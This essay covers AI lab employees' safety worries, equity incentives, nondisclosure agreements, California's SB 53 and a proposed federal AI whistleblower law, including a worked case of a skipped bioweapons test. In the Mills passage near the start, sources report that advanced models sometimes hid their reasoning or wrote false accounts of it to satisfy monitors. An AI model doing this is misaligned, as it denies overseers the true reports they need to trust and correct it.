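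Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied publicly the next day that Coxon was right. In 2023, Hubinger had defended safety policies as a practical way to get a pause. He now put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

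By November, the doubts extended to models that already existed. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. The sources also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

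Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and that keeping a model inside the company did not make it safe. Six days later, Anthropic announced its pause on new advanced models.

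### How representative these voices are

Nobody appears to have published a survey of a random sample of staff at these companies, so it is unclear how many share these views. If 25 of a company's 5,000 employees told a reporter they were worried, the share of all staff who were worried could still be 1% or 80%. Reporters also look for people with something alarming to say, and contented employees have little reason to contact them.

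The July statement has many more names, but signing it carried little risk for employees whose chief executive had also signed. Its request was also mild enough to attract people who disagreed about whether to slow down at all. The signatures show wide support for having the option to slow down, but they are weak evidence that staff opposed what their companies were doing.

Coxon gave up a job in a booming industry, which is good evidence that he meant what he said. It does not show that he was right or that his colleagues agreed, though two current Anthropic employees publicly did, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Hubinger's reply is unusual because he stayed in his job and had good reason to reassure people. But worried people are more likely to choose a career in alignment, so his estimate may be higher than a typical researcher's.

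Some biases work in the other direction. Staff who stay may keep quiet to protect their jobs, their friendships or the value of their shares. They may also come to believe that a model is safe because that belief is more comfortable. Sceptics suspect that warnings are a form of advertising, since a product that could threaten humanity must be powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, and he would seem to have little reason to promote an industry he was leaving.

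An outside group could settle much of this with an anonymous survey. It could ask a random sample of each company's staff whether they would have released the latest model on the date the company chose, and report the answers separately for safety staff, other researchers and the sales team. It should also ask how much of each person's wealth is in company shares, because a reassuring result would be hard to interpret without that information.

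### Paid in shares

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares, which usually vest, or become theirs to keep, gradually over several years. Someone who quits early normally loses the shares that have not vested. Employees therefore have a reason to stay and to want the company to grow quickly.

Suppose a researcher holds $4 million in shares, and a three-month delay to the next model would lower the share price by 10%. If she recommends the delay and the company agrees, she loses $400,000. She may recommend it anyway. Her shares would also fall if an unsafe model caused a disaster, but that may never happen, whereas the loss from a delay is nearly certain. Her incentive is therefore similar to the company's.

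Owning shares can also affect how staff act as a group. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. Employees had been expecting to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put that deal in doubt. Many also admired Altman or thought the board had explained itself badly, so money was not the only possible motive.

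A stock-market listing changes these incentives. Before a listing, employees can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, so the company has some power over people who have left. Once it is listed, they can sell on the open market, normally after a waiting period of several months. A researcher who has sold most of her shares can afford to object or resign. But she can also see every day how a delay affects the price of the shares she still has.

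Listing its shares also brings a company's staff under laws written to protect investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. If a company tells investors that it follows its safety policy, and an employee has good reason to think this is false, she may be able to report it as a misleading statement. Insider-trading law also generally bars employees from selling shares because of a failed safety test that investors do not know about.

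### Contracts, secrecy and chips

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. The shares had already vested, so OpenAI was threatening to take back pay he had earned. After press coverage, the company said it would not cancel vested shares, removed the promise from its standard exit papers, and released most former employees who had signed it.

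Anthropic had also used such clauses in some severance agreements. In version 2.0 of its safety policy, from October 2024, it promised not to use them in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

Non-disclosure agreements still apply, so a former employee may now be free to call a company reckless but not to reveal the test result that convinced her. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, because a rival could use a description of a training method to catch up. But the same agreement can also cover evidence that the method is dangerous. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies are increasingly using trade-secret lawsuits against competitors and former employees. A researcher deciding how much to reveal has to consider the risk of being sued, even if she would probably win.

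Competition also limits what researchers can publish. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews of research papers and a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. Such rules can slow safety work at other companies, which cannot build on results they have not seen. They also make it harder for a researcher to leave, because unpublished work does little for her reputation elsewhere.

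Safety researchers also have to compete with product teams for computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that amount. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned that month, complaining that his team had struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then moved to Anthropic.

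Anthropic does not publish how much of its computing power goes to safety research, and it dropped METR's planned check of how it divides that power. A researcher can compare what her team receives with what her managers promised, but outsiders cannot tell whether a safety team has too little until someone resigns over the shortage.

### What California protects

California's SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. Its rules have two levels, which LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains in detail.

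Safety policies used to be voluntary, but SB 53 now obliges a large developer to follow the policy it publishes. Breaking that policy is therefore a breach of the law, as is making a seriously misleading statement about it or failing to report a serious incident. Any employee who knows of such a breach can report it to the authorities, and the company may not punish her for doing so.

Reporting a danger is harder when no rule has been broken. SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve an AI helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing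 a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

It is unclear how many employees are covered. LawAI notes that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, because model theft can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only safety team members who handle catastrophic risks. Courts may have to decide, and until they do, a researcher cannot be sure which level applies to her.

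Late changes to the bill weakened these protections, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). One change, listed in a California State Assembly committee analysis, limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. Near misses may therefore not count, although they are often the best chance to fix a problem before anyone is hurt.

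These rules do not protect contractors. Companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous abilities, so some of the people most likely to find a problem risk the most by reporting it.

### A worked case: the skipped test

Suppose Elena, an employee in California, tests whether AI models can help someone make biological weapons. Her company's published safety policy requires a full set of these tests on the final version of every new model. Ten days before a launch, a rival releases a stronger product. Her manager cancels the last round of tests and tells her to reuse results from an earlier version.

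Elena should first check the wording of the policy. If it plainly requires tests on the final version, she has reasonable cause to believe that the company is about to break the law. She does not have to prove that the model is dangerous, or even be right about the breach, as long as her belief is reasonable. If the policy only calls for "appropriate testing", her position is much weaker. OpenAI used the ambiguity of its own policy to answer The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, and Elena's company could do the same.

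The table shows whom she can tell. The last column applies if she believes the model is dangerous but the company has followed its policy.

| Whom she tells | Protection if the company broke its policy | Protection if there is danger but no breach |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Yes | If she is a covered employee |
| The company's anonymous reporting channel | Very likely | If she is a covered employee |
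| California's attorney general | Yes | If she is a covered employee |
| A federal agency | Yes | If she is a covered employee |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Yes | No |
| A member of Congress | Unclear | Unclear |
| A journalist or the public | Not explicitly | Not explicitly |

The protection for reporting a breach comes partly from an older law that applies to every industry, set out in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024). SB 53 adds the protection in the last column. According to FindLaw's copy of the text, SB 53 also bars developers from using a contract to stop a covered employee from making these reports, so Elena's non-disclosure agreement cannot keep her from going to the attorney general. Under federal trade-secret law, she can also give the government confidential documents if she does so in confidence and only to report a suspected breach of the law, but she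 should not send them to a reporter.

Time is a bigger problem, because the launch is in ten days and the anonymous channel only has to give her an update every month and the board a summary every quarter. An anonymous report may also not stay anonymous if only four people know about the cancelled tests. LawAI points out that the law does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the person who made the report. Elena's best chance of stopping the launch is probably to write to the executive responsible for the safety policy, who can delay it, and to keep a record that she did. She can go to the attorney general at the same time, because the law does not require her to try internal channels first.

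If a company fires a researcher who made a report under California's SB 53, she has to show that the report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove that it would have fired her anyway. This helps her because employers can usually find another reason to fire someone. She could also ask a court to order the company to stop retaliating. LawAI expects successful whistleblowers to receive damages, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* warns that SB 53 is unclear about compensation and that lawsuits could be long and expensive.

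The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation. Anthropic earns that in about five seconds at its third-quarter rate. A large developer would worry more about Elena's lawsuit, the publicity, and the separate fine of up to $1 million for breaking SB 53 itself.

If Elena were a contractor, she would have none of the protections in the table unless she persuaded a court that her long-term, full-time work made her an employee. She would have more protection in New York, where the general whistleblower law covers contractors. That law protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even when the company has broken no law and only one person is at risk.

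### What a federal law would add

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would set a lower threshold for protecting whistleblowers nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties.

| | California's SB 53 and general law | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees; only covered employees for dangers that break no law | Current and former employees and contractors |
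| What they may report | Breaches of the law; catastrophic dangers | Breaches of federal law; failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger"; security flaws that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| Whom they may tell | Managers, investigators, the attorney general, government agencies | Managers, investigators, regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress |
| Remedy for retaliation | Court orders; extent of damages disputed | Job back, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs |
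| Private arbitration | SB 53 does not rule it out | No employer can require it |

Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Hugging Face break-in. Suppose an OpenAI employee had seen beforehand that the test environment was unsafe and told a government agency. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected that person. The expected damage was probably far below California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, but "substantial and specific danger" describes the situation well. This standard has protected government employees for decades, and courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe before reporting a danger.

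But the federal act would be of limited help to Elena, because skipping a test that a California law requires is not a breach of federal law. She would have to argue that the company had failed to respond to a specific danger, and without the test results she might not know whether a danger existed. California's rule is better suited to broken promises, and the federal rule to dangers that no promise covers. Employees in California could use both, because the bill has no clause overriding state law.

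A remedy after the event would not stop a launch either, because customers would have been using the model for months by the time a whistleblower received it. Under the bill, she would first complain to the Labor Department and could sue if it had not made a final decision within 180 days. If she earned $500,000 a year and was out of work for a year, double back pay would give her $1 million plus interest, which would make it easier to take the risk of speaking up.

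The bill was still in the Senate's health, education and labour committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That month, Grassley and Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December. The draft Great American AI Act also contained whistleblower rules, but its other provisions were much more contested. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley welcomed the backing of 22 whistleblower and AI groups.

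### What staff pressure has changed

The clearest success for AI staff was OpenAI's decision to change its exit papers. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign exposed the terms, the press reported them, and the company dropped them within days. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. Kokotajlo's case also reached Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman about OpenAI's restrictive agreements in 2024, and *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by the senator's office, gave such agreements as a reason for the bill. A small group can therefore get a specific rule changed, especially one that is embarrassing to defend, but none of this changed how OpenAI trained or released a model.

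Staff can reverse major decisions, and they have had the most power when many threatened to leave at once. This happened at OpenAI, where Altman returned within five days of the board dismissing him, although investors and Microsoft were also pressing for his return. At Google, about 4,000 employees signed a petition in 2018 against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it dropped that commitment in February 2025.

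Coxon's resignation got far more attention than most. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that two other senators were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill a week after the resignation. Congress had passed neither bill by December. Amodei published his essay on pacing four days after Coxon resigned, but he gave other reasons for it and may already have been writing it, so the resignation may have affected only its timing.

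*Pacing the Frontier* had little visible effect on the government. It may have helped executives discuss a slowdown, since they could point to support among their own staff. One signatory, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, later proposed perplexity as a shared measure of AI progress, the kind of technical tool the statement asked for. He did this as a senior executive, though, and could have done it without the statement.

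Job candidates may have some influence too, if Amodei is right that rivals adopt a safety practice after a few recruits name it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good but worries about false signals. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice she cares little about, and a rival could overestimate how much it matters for recruitment.

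Amodei has not said which practices spread this way, so his claim is hard to check. The timing of the safety policies does not support it. The effect is more likely for things candidates can see and compare, such as freedom to publish or the size of the safety team. Rivals could help test the claim by saying whether they have ever changed a practice after losing a candidate.

Internal warnings leave the least evidence. Executives may often fix a problem after a private complaint without anyone outside hearing about it. The cases that become public are mostly disputes. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised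 Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a former xAI engineer sued the company in June. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that he says he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and bias in xAI's chatbot, Grok.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right in either dispute. But a firing can make colleagues more careful about what they say, even if they do not know whether it was retaliation. SB 53 requires quarterly reports to the board, which could help because directors will at least hear of warnings that a manager has ignored.

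Political donations are the weakest of these tools for most researchers. AI company employees gave roughly $2 million to the Public First super PAC, less than a tenth of what OpenAI's president and his wife gave to the other side. A $10,000 donation equals about 0.05% of what Public First had spent on federal candidates by July. Public filings also list the donor's name and employer, so colleagues can see that she funded the opponents of a group her company's president supports. No public evidence connects employees' donations to a change in any law. A researcher could probably do more by explaining a technical rule to the officials drafting it, if her employer allows her to.

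### Whether to work inside or outside

Researchers who stay say that someone careful should be involved. Safety researchers inside a company can study its strongest models, build protections such as Anthropic's filters, and object before a launch. If they all left, the company would probably continue with people who worried less. Hubinger seems to take this view, since he thinks the danger is real and there is no plan for it, yet he is still working on the problem.

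Coxon replies that this argument keeps everyone in the race. Each researcher stays because others would carry on without them, and each company races for the same reason. A respected safety team may also make a company look more trustworthy than it is, which helps it recruit staff and reassure officials. Researchers who leave can speak more freely, and once they sell their shares, they no longer have a financial stake in the company.

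Whether a researcher should leave depends partly on the job. Coxon helped to make models more capable, while Hubinger tries to make them safe, so both could have chosen correctly. If a pretraining researcher leaves, the company may slow down slightly until it replaces her, but if an alignment researcher leaves, it may lose protections without slowing down.

Both effects are smaller if the company can replace a researcher who leaves. Suppose a safety researcher would find 20 serious flaws in a year, and the person who would get her job would find 17. If she stays, the company finds three more flaws, and she should compare that with what she could do elsewhere. The difference could be much larger if her field is so specialised that the company would struggle to find anyone else, or if her replacement would be reluctant to report bad news.

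Safety work may also help companies go faster. In Gan's model, it still reduced the risk overall, but a shared limit on speed reduced it much more. One person has little chance of bringing about such a limit, so this does not mean every safety researcher should go into politics.

METR and other outside evaluators depend on the companies for access, and former employees' knowledge goes out of date quickly when leading models appear every few days. But outside groups still need people who know how the companies work. Without them, they may not know which documents to ask for or which test results look too good. Working at a company for a few years and then moving to an evaluator or a regulator might be more useful than spending a whole career in either place.

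Moving to a rival is the most common way to leave, and it does the least to slow the race. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021, hoping to build a more responsible company. They wrote the first responsible scaling policy (RSP), but they also created one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. Their departure made AI safer only if the example they set outweighs how much they sped up development.

A researcher who decides to stay can borrow an idea from the early safety policies and write down in advance what would make her leave. Her conditions might include a cancelled safety test, a misleading public report or a broken promise about computing power. These conditions are easier to set before a launch is close and a large block of shares is about to vest. She should give the list to a friend outside the company, because Anthropic and OpenAI both rewrote their own conditions when their models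 came close to meeting them.
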